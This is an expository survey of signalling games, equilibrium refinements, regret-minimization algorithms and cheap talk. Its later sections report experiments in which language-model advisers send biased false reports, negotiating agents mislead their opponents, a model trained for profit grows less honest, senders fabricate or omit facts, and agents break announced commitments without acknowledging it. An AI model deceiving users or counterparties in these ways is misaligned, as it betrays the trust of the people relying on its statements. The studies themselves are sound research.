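Players might instead learn from experience what unexpected signals mean. In *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017), Fudenberg and Kevin He model senders who experiment with signals and receivers who observe the results. Types better suited to a signal experiment with it more than other types do, and long-lived receivers mostly learn this.

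If only one level of certification is available, high-quality providers should try it at least as often as low-quality ones, and customers should learn not to treat it as a mark of low quality. This alone would not break the pooling equilibrium, because customers who assumed that both types try certification equally often would pay a certified provider 2 − p, the same as they pay any other provider, and the money spent on certification would be wasted.

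Sahitaj and colleagues tested whether standard learning algorithms find equilibria. They ran four algorithms 50 times from each kind of starting point on signalling games with two types, two signals and two actions. All four almost always reached equilibrium when the game had a single equilibrium without randomization. They also reliably reached an equilibrium in a game modelled on Spence's, but the starting point determined which one. Simple learning therefore doesn't reproduce the equilibrium selections that theorists make by reasoning about beliefs.

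The algorithms did much worse in a game whose only equilibrium is semi-separating. Three of them never reached it, even when they started nearby, and their strategies mostly kept changing until the run ended. Only optimistic mirror ascent, which adjusts for how the other player's strategy seems to be changing, reached it, and it did so in every run. It was also the only one to succeed in a version with four types. From nearby starting points it needed a median of about 9,900 steps, compared with about 40 in the smaller game, and from random ones it failed in 18% of runs.

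Sahitaj and colleagues trace the difference to strictness. In a strict equilibrium, each type has one best signal and the receiver has one best response to each signal, so a player who departs slightly gets a lower payoff and learning corrects the departure. They prove that, among outcomes in which senders use every signal, strict equilibria are exactly those with a local stability property that makes certain learning algorithms return from nearby points. A player who randomizes in equilibrium is indifferent between the options it uses, so it has no direct incentive to move towards the equilibrium probabilities.

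### When applications became cheap to write

Language models have provided a test of Spence's theory because they let workers produce one costly signal, the tailored job proposal, with almost no effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

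Before language models came into wide use, tailored proposals worked much like certification. Workers who put in more effort wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ran from $30 to $250. After language models came into wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted job completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

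In Spence's model, a signal can still work after its cost falls. If certification became ten times cheaper, high-quality providers could still distinguish themselves by buying ten times as much. This doesn't work for tailored proposals, because a proposal can only be tailored so far and able workers lose their cost advantage once software does the tailoring.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a signalling model to the earlier data and then removed the signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tended to have higher costs and could not compete on price alone. These are the model's estimates of the effect of losing the signal alone, not observed changes in hiring. The observed collapse in the value of tailoring, which the theory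 predicts, is more direct evidence.

### Bluffing by language models

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, used the Strategic Claim game to test whether language models signal as the theory predicts. Pairs of models played ten rounds at a time. In each round, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims either that number or a higher one, which is a bluff. At the same time, it sets a threshold and challenges the opponent's claim if it is at or above that number. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. When a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 and the bluffer loses 4, so claims carry a risk, unlike costless messages. When a player challenges an honest claim, the challenger loses 2 and the honest player gains 2.

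If a claim is a bluff with probability q, a challenge earns 4q − 2(1 − q) on average, which is zero at q = 1/3. Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed an equilibrium in which q = 1/3. A player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A third of all claims are therefore bluffs, as are two-thirds of the claims by players holding 3 or less.

Five models gave enough usable answers to compare with this. With numbers of 3 or less, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 73% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 71%, DeepSeek V3 63%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 29% and GPT-4o-mini 11%. The first three rates are close to the equilibrium's 67%, but those models did not bluff with the right numbers. Claude Haiku, for example, bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas the equilibrium rates are 100%, 100% and zero. For every language model, a single bluffing rate fitted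 to some games predicted choices in other games at least as well as any game-theoretic model tested.

Players have little reason to follow the equilibrium closely. Against an opponent who plays it, a player with a 1 or 2 earns nothing by claiming it honestly and an average of 0.25 points by bluffing any number from 3 to 6. A player with a 3 averages 0.25 whether or not it bluffs. Someone who never bluffed would lose only about 0.08 points per round from an average of 1.375. Claude Haiku's bluffs with a 3 contradict the equilibrium's prediction, but they would not lower its average score against an equilibrium opponent.

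When Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the game's story with a formal description or a bare list of payoffs, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate rose from 8% to 67% and 65%, respectively, while Claude Haiku's stayed between 58% and 59%. The rewritten prompts also dropped the word "bluff" and displayed the range of legal claims each round, so removing the story may not have caused the increase.

These figures correct the first version of the paper, which reported that the models converged to within 4% of an equilibrium bluffing rate of 0.340. That rate was calculated from the wrong payoffs, and the correct rate for numbers of 3 or less is 2/3. The apparent convergence was also largely an artifact of missing answers. A limit on response length cut off models that reason at length before they could answer, and the software recorded each missing answer as a claim of 1. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's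 turns and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. Because these claims were counted as honest, they lowered the average bluffing rate in the last two rounds to 0.344, compared with 0.52 among real answers.

In an auction that Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran for comparison, the software replaced missing bids with half the bidder's value, which is the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 gave no usable answer 89% of the time, so its recorded bids looked nearly perfect.

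## Perfect Bayesian equilibrium in longer games

A signalling game ends when the receiver responds, so the receiver never has to revise the beliefs it forms after an unexpected message. In a negotiation with many rounds, a player who makes an unexpected offer in the first round may make several more, and the others have to keep revising beliefs that were based on a guess. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium needs extra rules for such games, and economists still disagree about which ones.

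### An empty threat

Suppose an entrant can stay out of a market, enter with a weak product, or enter with a strong one. The incumbent sees whether the entrant has entered, but not with which product, and then accommodates or fights. The payoffs, listed with the entrant's first, come from an example in Pommey's *Game Theory: Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*.

| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
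|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Enters with a weak product | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Enters with a strong product | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomization. In one, the entrant enters with the strong product and the incumbent accommodates. In the other, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. This threat is not credible, since fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 1 whichever product it faces, but the incumbent never has to carry it out.

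Economists usually exclude empty threats with subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965. A subgame is a part of the game that starts at a single decision point, includes everything that can follow, and doesn't split any information set. Subgame perfection requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. If the incumbent could see the product, a subgame would start after each kind of entry, and fighting would not be an equilibrium strategy in either. Because the incumbent can't see it, the only subgame is the whole game, and subgame perfection doesn't exclude the threat, even though the incumbent would do better not to fight whichever product it faces.

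Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires the incumbent to have a belief about whether the entrant's product is weak or strong. If the incumbent puts probability μ on the weak product, accommodating earns it 2μ + (1 − μ) = 1 + μ and fighting earns it μ. Accommodating is better for every μ, so the incumbent would not carry out its threat to fight, and the entrant comes in with the strong product.

The best response often depends on the belief. In an example from Magazinnik's *Dynamic Games of Incomplete Information*, a country can secretly send a small fleet or a big one against an island, and the defenders want to resist only a small one. If they expect a big fleet, they give in, so the attacker would rather send a small one. If they expect a small fleet, they resist, so the attacker would rather send a big one. Every equilibrium involves randomizing, and one has to solve for the strategies and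 beliefs together.

### Four conditions on beliefs

Fudenberg and Tirole's *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (1991) sets out conditions on beliefs for games in which chance draws each player's type independently at the start and everyone then sees every move. Suppose a buyer is negotiating with suppliers A and B, each of which has either low or high costs, and all offers are public.

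Beliefs about different players must stay independent. If the buyer thinks each of the two suppliers has a low cost with probability 1/2, it must put probability 1/4 on both costs being low. It can't be certain that the two costs are the same, however strange the offers have been.

Players must use Bayes' rule wherever it applies, even after a surprise. Suppose the buyer expected A to open at 100 whatever its cost, and A opens at 80. As with an unexpected signal, the buyer may adopt any belief, say a probability of 0.5 that A's cost is low. Suppose also that from then on a low-cost supplier would cut its price again with probability 0.8 and a high-cost one with probability 0.2. If A cuts again, the buyer must raise its probability of a low cost to 0.8. The buyer may choose its belief freely again only if A does something that no type it still considers possible would do.

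A player's action can change beliefs only about that player. Fudenberg and Tirole called this condition "no signaling what you don't know". If seller B makes an unexpected offer, the buyer may revise its belief about B's cost but not about seller A's, which B doesn't know.

Finally, any two players must hold the same belief about a third. After A's offer of 80, the buyer can't put probability 0.9 on A having a low cost while B puts it at 0.1. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, shows with a three-player example that Bayes' rule alone allows such disagreement.

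The last condition is the hardest to defend. Manea's lecture notes include the objection that different players need not have the same theory about something that was not supposed to happen. The usual defence is that equilibrium already assumes that players agree about one another's strategies. Fudenberg and Tirole wrote in their textbook that they were not sure they found this convincing. The defence is even less convincing for AI agents from different developers, which may not even start from the same prior.

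Many economists impose only some of these conditions, or don't say which. According to Battigalli, there is "no universally accepted notion of PBE", although applied work uses the term constantly. One paper's perfect Bayesian equilibrium of a negotiation may therefore meet a looser standard than another's.

### Sequential equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a stricter concept, sequential equilibrium, in 1982. As in perfect Bayesian equilibrium, every player best responds at every information set given its beliefs. The beliefs must also be what Bayes' rule would give if players made rare mistakes. More precisely, there must be a sequence of strategies that approaches the equilibrium strategies, with each strategy in the sequence giving every action positive probability. The beliefs calculated from this sequence by Bayes' rule must approach the equilibrium beliefs.

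In the entry game, suppose the entrant plans to stay out but might enter by mistake. If the probability of entering is ε with the weak product and 3ε with the strong one, an incumbent that sees entry believes the product is weak with probability ε/(4ε) = 1/4, however small ε is. If the probability for the strong product is ε² instead, this belief is 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. Small mistakes can justify any belief in this game, but no belief makes fighting the incumbent's best response.

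They are more restrictive when the player making the mistake is uninformed. Suppose a dealer doesn't know whether a car is a lemon. The dealer can't make mistakes more often with lemons than with good cars, so a buyer who sees a mistake learns nothing about the car. This is the rule against signalling what you don't know. Manea notes that the requirement about mistakes also implies the other three conditions.

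In games with observed actions and independent types, every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Fudenberg and Tirole's sense. They proved that the two concepts coincide if each player has at most two types or if the game has only two periods. With three types and more periods, they can differ. Suppose a supplier's cost can be low, medium or high, and its first offer has convinced the buyer that the cost is low. The supplier then makes one of two moves, X or Y, that a low-cost supplier would never make. Medium-cost and high-cost suppliers are equally likely to make X, and equally likely to make Y. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions let the buyer assign probability 0.9 to medium cost and 0.1 to high cost after X, and the reverse after Y. Sequential equilibrium requires the same ratio after both moves, because the ratio depends only on how likely each of these types was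 to have made the first offer by mistake.

Sequential equilibrium has the advantage of a single definition, and every finite game has at least one sequential equilibrium. But economists rarely use it in applied work, as Watson (2025) points out in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*. Constructing the sequences is laborious in complicated games, and the definition doesn't cover games with infinitely many actions, such as ones where a player can name any price.

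### Arbitrary game trees

Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions don't apply when players can't see one another's moves. Bonanno (2010), in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, extended the equilibrium concept to every finite game by borrowing from the AGM theory of belief revision. The theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

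Bonanno ranks all the possible histories of a game, meaning all the sequences of moves up to some point, by how plausible they are. Adding a move can never make a history more plausible. At every decision point, at least one move leaves it equally plausible, and the same moves do so throughout an information set. Chance moves always leave plausibility unchanged. The strategies and beliefs fit the ranking if two things hold:

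1. The moves that players make with positive probability are exactly those that preserve plausibility.
2. The histories to which a player gives positive probability are exactly the most plausible ones in its information set.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense has strategies and beliefs that fit some ranking of histories by plausibility. Beliefs must also follow Bayes' rule among equally plausible histories, and every player must best respond to its beliefs.

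Bonanno gives payoffs for a three-player game that shows what the ranking excludes. To illustrate the game, suppose player 1 can drop a request, send it directly to player 3, or send it through player 2, who passes it on either unchanged or altered. Player 3 sees only that a request has arrived.

| | Player 3 accepts | Player 3 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 drops the request | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
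| Sent directly | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sent through player 2, unchanged | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Sent through player 2, altered | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 drops the request, player 2 would pass it on unchanged, and player 3 would reject it. The whole game is again the only subgame, so this equilibrium is subgame perfect. Rejecting makes sense only if player 3 puts probability at least 1/2 on an altered request. But player 2's strategy is to leave requests unchanged, so an altered request is always less plausible than an unchanged one, and player 3 must give it probability zero. Player 3 should therefore accept, and player 1 should send the request directly.

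Every sequential equilibrium meets Bonanno's definition, and every equilibrium that meets it is subgame perfect. Neither statement holds in reverse. Bonanno's definition is looser than sequential equilibrium partly because it doesn't compare the sizes of different surprises, so it can allow beliefs that seem unreasonable.

An example from Watson, retold here as a sale, shows the problem. A machine is equally likely to work or be broken, and the seller doesn't know which. The seller picks an inspection, and the buyer sees both the choice and the result. Buying earns the buyer 1 if the machine works and −2 if it is broken. The seller wants a sale either way. The seller's best inspection passes every working machine and half the broken ones. A machine that passes then works with probability 2/3, which is just enough for the buyer to buy, so the seller makes a sale 75% of the time. A perfectly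 accurate inspection would produce a sale only 50% of the time.

There is nevertheless a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the seller picks the accurate inspection. The seller doesn't switch to a more lenient one because the buyer would then become certain that the machine is broken. The buyer would thus be inferring from the seller's choice something the seller doesn't know. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions can't exclude this equilibrium, since the buyer never sees chance's move. Bonanno's definition doesn't exclude it either, because it allows "broken machine, lenient inspection" to be more plausible than "working machine, lenient inspection". Sequential equilibrium does exclude it, at least if there are finitely many inspections to choose from.

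Watson proposes a rule called plain consistency that also covers the infinite case. If a player regards two matters as independent and learns something separate about each, it must update its beliefs about each separately, even if something it learned had probability zero. Here the surprise concerns only the choice of inspection, so the buyer still starts from even odds on the machine and ends at 2/3 after a pass.

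### Counterfactual regret minimization

One can solve these examples by hand, but a card game or a negotiation of realistic size needs an algorithm. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced the best known, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in 2007. It has each player play against the other over and over and shift towards actions that would have done better:

1. Start with strategies that choose among the available actions with equal probability.
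2. At every information set, calculate what each action would earn if both players followed their current strategies afterwards. Subtract what the current strategy earns there. The difference is the regret for not having chosen that action.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to this point if the player did everything it could to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part.
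4. Add the result to a running total for each action. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their totals, ignoring those with negative totals. If no total is positive, choose with equal probability.
5. After many rounds, return the average of all the strategies used, giving more weight to rounds in which the player's own strategy was more likely to reach the information set.

Suppose that at one point in a poker game, calling is worth 2 to a player, raising is worth 1 and folding is worth 0. The player's current strategy chooses each with probability 1/3, so it earns 1 on average. Each action's regret is its value minus this average, which gives 1 for calling, 0 for raising and −1 for folding. If the opponent's play lets the game reach this point a tenth of the time, the regrets count as 0.1, 0 and −0.1. If the running totals of these weighted regrets are later 3 for calling,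 1 for raising and −5 for folding, the player calls with probability 3/4 and raises with probability 1/4.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average strategies produced by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) approach a Nash equilibrium. Two-player poker is such a game. Programs built on variants of CFR essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold'em in 2015 and beat professionals at the no-limit version in 2017. In 2019 another program beat professionals at six-player poker, where CFR is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium.

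CFR is designed to find only a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent never lets the game reach some point, step 3 multiplies every regret there by zero, so play at that point stops improving and can contain empty threats. In the entry game, CFR starting from equal probabilities drops the incumbent's threat after one round because the entrant sometimes enters at first, but CFR does not guarantee that empty threats will be removed in general.

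### PBE-CFR

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapted CFR to search for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, calculates regrets at each information set as if play had reached it, using the player's beliefs about which decision point they are at. Unlike CFR, it doesn't multiply these regrets by the chance of reaching the information set, so players keep improving their strategies at information sets that play never reaches. At the end, it takes an unweighted average of the strategies.

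After each round, the algorithm updates the beliefs, using Bayes' rule at information sets that play can reach. At the others, it builds a plausibility ranking from the current strategies and divides the probability equally among the most plausible decision points in the set. The work per round grows in proportion to the number of points in the game tree and, at worst, to the square of the largest number of actions at any point.

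For two-player zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues prove that the result approaches a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. After T rounds, a player can gain at most Δ × |A|/√T by changing its action at any one information set, where Δ is the range of its payoffs and |A| is the number of actions there. This bound is very conservative. With a payoff range of 20 and four actions, it guarantees a gain of at most 0.01 only after 64 million rounds.

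Most negotiations are not zero-sum, since both sides can gain from a deal. For these games, the evidence that PBE-CFR works comes from tests rather than a proof. Konicki and colleagues ran it on about 2,000 games derived from a version of the card game Goofspiel with random payoffs, in which neither player sees the chance event drawn in each round. The table shows the largest regret at any information set in each game, averaged over the games. Payoffs were around 10.

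| Rounds | Smaller games | Larger games |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

A regret of 0.01 is small enough for most purposes when payoffs are around 10. But regret hardly falls after 1,000 rounds. If it shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, as the bound for zero-sum games does, it would have fallen by more than half between rounds 1,000 and 5,000. So the tests show that the algorithm gets close to an equilibrium in these games, but they don't show that it would ever reach one. It usually took longer than ordinary CFR, though the times were of the same order of magnitude.

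### Computing a yardstick for a real negotiation

To use such an algorithm as a benchmark, someone has to write down every move available at each point, what each player sees, the payoffs at every ending and the prior over types. The game tree soon becomes too large for this. Suppose two agents are dividing three books, two hats and a ball, which they can do in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. If each offer can also disclose or withhold a hint about the agent's alternatives, there are 48 possible offers. There are then about 65 quadrillion possible sequences of ten offers, before counting the agents' types or anything they might say in ordinary language.

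One way around this is to build a smaller model from simulations. Konicki and colleagues start with a game tree containing only a few strategies and solve it. They then use reinforcement learning to train a good response to the solution in the full simulator, add that response to the tree, and repeat. They compared PBE-CFR with ordinary CFR for solving the small tree. In the Goofspiel-like game, PBE-CFR mostly led to models whose solutions did better in the full game. The test closest to what AI negotiators do was a bargaining game much like the one above, and neither method was clearly better there. Konicki and colleagues suggest that this is because the players often revealed their hints, so there were few points at which beliefs mattered.

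Seemingly harmless details of the model can also change the answer. Manea discusses an example by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens in which player 1 can end the game with a payoff of 2 for each player, or continue by choosing left or right. If the game continues, player 2 also chooses left or right, without seeing which direction player 1 chose. Player 1 gets 0 if it goes left. If it goes right, it gets 1 when player 2 goes left and 4 when player 2 goes right. Player 2 gets 1 for matching player 1's direction and 0 otherwise.

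If player 1 chooses between ending the game, going left and going right in a single move, there is a sequential equilibrium in which it ends the game and gets 2. If it didn't end the game, player 2 would assume it had gone left and go left too, so going right would earn player 1 only 1. Now suppose player 1 first decides whether to continue and then picks a direction. Once it has continued, right is better for it than left whatever player 2 does. Player 2 must expect this and go right, so player 1 continues and gets 4. The available outcomes are the same in both versions, but player 1's equilibrium payoff in the first can be half that in the second.

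How accurately players observe each other's actions can matter just as much. Lecture notes from Ohio State University, *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, describe an example by Kyle Bagwell in which a leader gets 5 by committing to an aggressive action that a follower sees before responding. If there is even a tiny chance that the follower sees the wrong action, the only equilibrium without randomization gives the leader 4. The follower already knows the leader's equilibrium action, so it attributes any contrary observation to error. The leader can then change its action without affecting the response, so it gains nothing from committing. If the players can randomize, there is also an equilibrium close to the original one.

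Judging an agent against particular opponents requires less information. One can calculate the most that any strategy would have earned against them and subtract what the agent's own strategy earned. This still requires knowing the payoffs, the probabilities of the opponents' types, and how the opponents would have responded to moves the agent never made. When the opponents are software, one can often learn these responses by running them again.

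## Messages that cost nothing to send

In the signalling models, certification and tailored proposals carried information because they took less money or effort for some types than for others. Most of what AI agents exchange is ordinary text, which every type can send with almost no money or effort. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free, bind no one and cannot be checked. An online shop's AI agent uses cheap talk when it tells a customer how powerful a laptop to buy. The customer may still benefit from listening, because the shop doesn't want the laptop returned. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information gets through when the two sides' interests are similar but not identical.

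### Why advice comes in intervals

Suppose the power the customer needs is a number ω, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the sender knows ω. After reading the sender's message, the receiver chooses an action a, here the laptop's power, and loses (a − ω)². The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so its ideal action is higher than the receiver's by b, the sender's bias. Both sides know b.

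Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If b is 0.12 and the customer believes every report, a sender that sees 0.40 does best to report 0.52. A customer who expects this will subtract 0.12 from every report, but then the sender does better to add 0.24, and so on. In any code that gives each state its own message, the sender gains by sending the message for a state 0.12 higher.

Vaguer messages can hold in equilibrium because they don't let the sender exaggerate slightly. Suppose only a few messages are in use, each leading to a different action. The sender picks the message whose action is closest to its ideal, ω + b, so the states in which it sends a given message form an interval. The receiver learns only which interval ω is in, and its best response is the midpoint of that interval.

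Let t be the cut between a lower interval of length L and an upper interval of length M. A sender exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred action, t + b, lies halfway between the midpoints t − L/2 and t + M/2. The halfway point is t + (M − L)/4, so M = L + 4b, and each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

If there are N intervals and the lowest has length L, their lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. L can be positive only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. When b is 0.12, 2bN(N − 1) is 0.48 for two intervals and 1.44 for three, so there can be at most two. The lower one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one 0.74, and the receiver chooses 0.13 or 0.63. A sender that sees 0.26 would like an action of 0.38, which is 0.25 away from each of the receiver's two choices. When b is 0.01, up to seven intervals are possible, and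 when b is 0.25 or more, the message conveys no information.

Crawford and Sobel proved that such equilibria exist under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and fixed mistakes in the proof, and the theorem still holds.

The theory sets only an upper limit on how much the sender reveals. As *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. Here the receiver would always choose 0.5.

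Vague messages hurt the sender too. With two intervals, the receiver loses 0.035 on average and the sender 0.050, compared with 0.083 and 0.098 under babbling. If the receiver could learn ω exactly, it would lose nothing and the sender would lose only b², or 0.014. The sender would therefore gladly promise to be honest before seeing ω, but the receiver would have no reason to believe the promise.

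### Language models as advisers

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender and collected 39,569 responses. Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximize its own payoff, and some stressed accuracy and honesty. A statistical decoder fitted to each model's messages played the receiver.

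The table compares how much the messages revealed with the most they could reveal in any equilibrium of this kind. The scale runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for messages that identify which twentieth of the range the state is in. The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the format rules in 16% of its responses.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Equilibrium maximum | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
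| 0 | No limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as it allows. They typically reported the state plus their bias instead of using intervals, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would report 0.52. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the state.

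Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told the models that the equilibrium consists of intervals and how many there are. With this information, among the four reasoning models, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct equilibrium interval in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20–64%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did.

To check whether the reasoning models were calculating the intervals, the researchers gave them an interval count that was too high to be possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the count and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages. The other models did so at most 2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 often sent labels such as "Interval 9" instead. Even Gemini may have remembered the formula rather than derived it, since it is a standard textbook result.

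The original analysis did not show the difference between the two groups of models because the decoder took the first number in each message and treated these numbers as points on a single scale. This worked when messages were plain numbers. But after the hint, it put the 7 in "Interval 7" on the same scale as the 0.51 in "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]". GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages at a bias of 0.01, but the decoder found only two intervals and a score of 0.170. A corrected decoder found six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the theoretical 0.529. The researchers also added a check that compares the interval stated in each message with the correct ones and requires no fitting.

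### Honesty, strategy or habit

These advisers were hardly truthful, despite the paper's title. A model that sees 0.40 and reports 0.52 makes a false statement, and a customer who believed it would choose exactly the action that best serves the model's assigned goal. The models added their bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

The models may still be able to reason strategically, because adding the bias is the best response to a receiver who takes reports at face value, and the prompts didn't say whether the receiver knew about the bias. In the level-k theories that Crawford and Iriberri applied to auctions, a player who thinks only one step ahead behaves this way. The behavior could also be a habit of answering questions about numbers with a precise number. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because changing the prompt's emphasis hardly changed the messages.

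The setup also gave the models no reason to be vague. The decoder had learned how each model's messages related to the state, so it could undo the exaggeration, and the sender lost only about b². Telling models about the equilibrium raised their losses in 29 of 32 cases. The equilibrium assumes a receiver who distrusts precise claims, but the decoder could always correct the models' messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say that the results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

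People over-communicate too. In Hsieh and Wang's *Cheap Talk Games* (2016), Taiwanese subjects played games in which an adviser had an incentive to exaggerate, and the advisers' messages revealed more than equilibrium predicts. Earlier experiments by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found the same, and also that people reveal less as interests diverge. For both people and language models, the theory correctly predicts this decline but underestimates how much information is revealed. Its prediction for bidders' profits in larger auctions was similarly right about the direction of the effect but not its size.

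### Misleading bargainers and trusting ones

An adviser and a customer both want the customer to get a suitable laptop. Two parties haggling over a price agree only in wanting a deal, so they have more reason to mislead and distrust each other.

In *Used Car Salesbots*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model play a buyer and a seller of groceries, who exchanged offers and free-form messages for up to six rounds. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only a range for its opponent's. Another language model then rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4.

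For the five models tested, the informed side's honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The uninformed side's credulity averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A second judge ranked the conditions almost identically but distinguished lying from misleading differently, so the exact scores mean little.

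Misleading the other side didn't get agents a better deal. The uninformed side ended up with 58–70% of the gains from trade, whereas under standard bargaining theory the informed side should get most of them. Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond their opponent's true limit about two-thirds of the time, and informed agents made concessions. When the researchers allowed offers but no messages, informed sellers run by GPT-5.2 did better, and informed buyers did about the same.

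Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that depended only on its own gains. It got better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35 when trained as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when trained as a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. These results come from one small model, but the reward included no term for deception, and developers who train negotiating agents are likely to reward profit in much the same way.

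### Claims that someone can check

Messages that the receiver can verify are not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into cheap talk and "verifiable disclosure", in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie.

The equilibrium is very different when sellers can prove what they say. Suppose used cars have battery scores of 1, 2 or 3, equally often, and any seller can show a reliable test report for free. If nobody did, buyers would assume an average score of 2, so sellers with a 3 would show their reports. The remaining cars would then average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would show theirs as well. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by showing a report, so buyers can infer their score from their silence. The argument fails if checking is expensive or some honest sellers have no report, because sellers may then stay silent for reasons other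 than a low score.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested language models in a setting between these extremes. A sender described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car with 12 or 24 attributes. Half of the attributes were verifiable, but the receiver could check only a few before guessing the value of every attribute. Each claim slightly reduced the sender's payoff, and the sender was penalized if a check exposed a lie.

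The researchers also tested one pair of models, a Grok 4.1 Fast sender and a GPT-5 mini receiver, both without verification and with automatic verification of every claim. Without verification, the sender fabricated and exaggerated much more. With automatic verification, it mostly stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's guesses were most accurate with automatic verification and least accurate without any. The theory predicts less lying when claims can be checked, but it also predicts that omission stops working when evidence is free and reliable. In this experiment, making a claim still seems to have cost something, so even an honest sender had a reason to leave things out.

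Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best senders but a poor receiver, and Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. The evidence is weak because it covers only five models, and two of them don't fit the pattern. Grok did well in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. A company that tests only how persuasive its agent is could miss that the agent is easy to persuade.

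### Announcing one move and making another

Agents can also say what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do.

How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games where agents broke their word most, their private plans had already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. A companion paper, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that nine models playing one-shot games broke their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and that most of the models did so without acknowledging it in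 their text.

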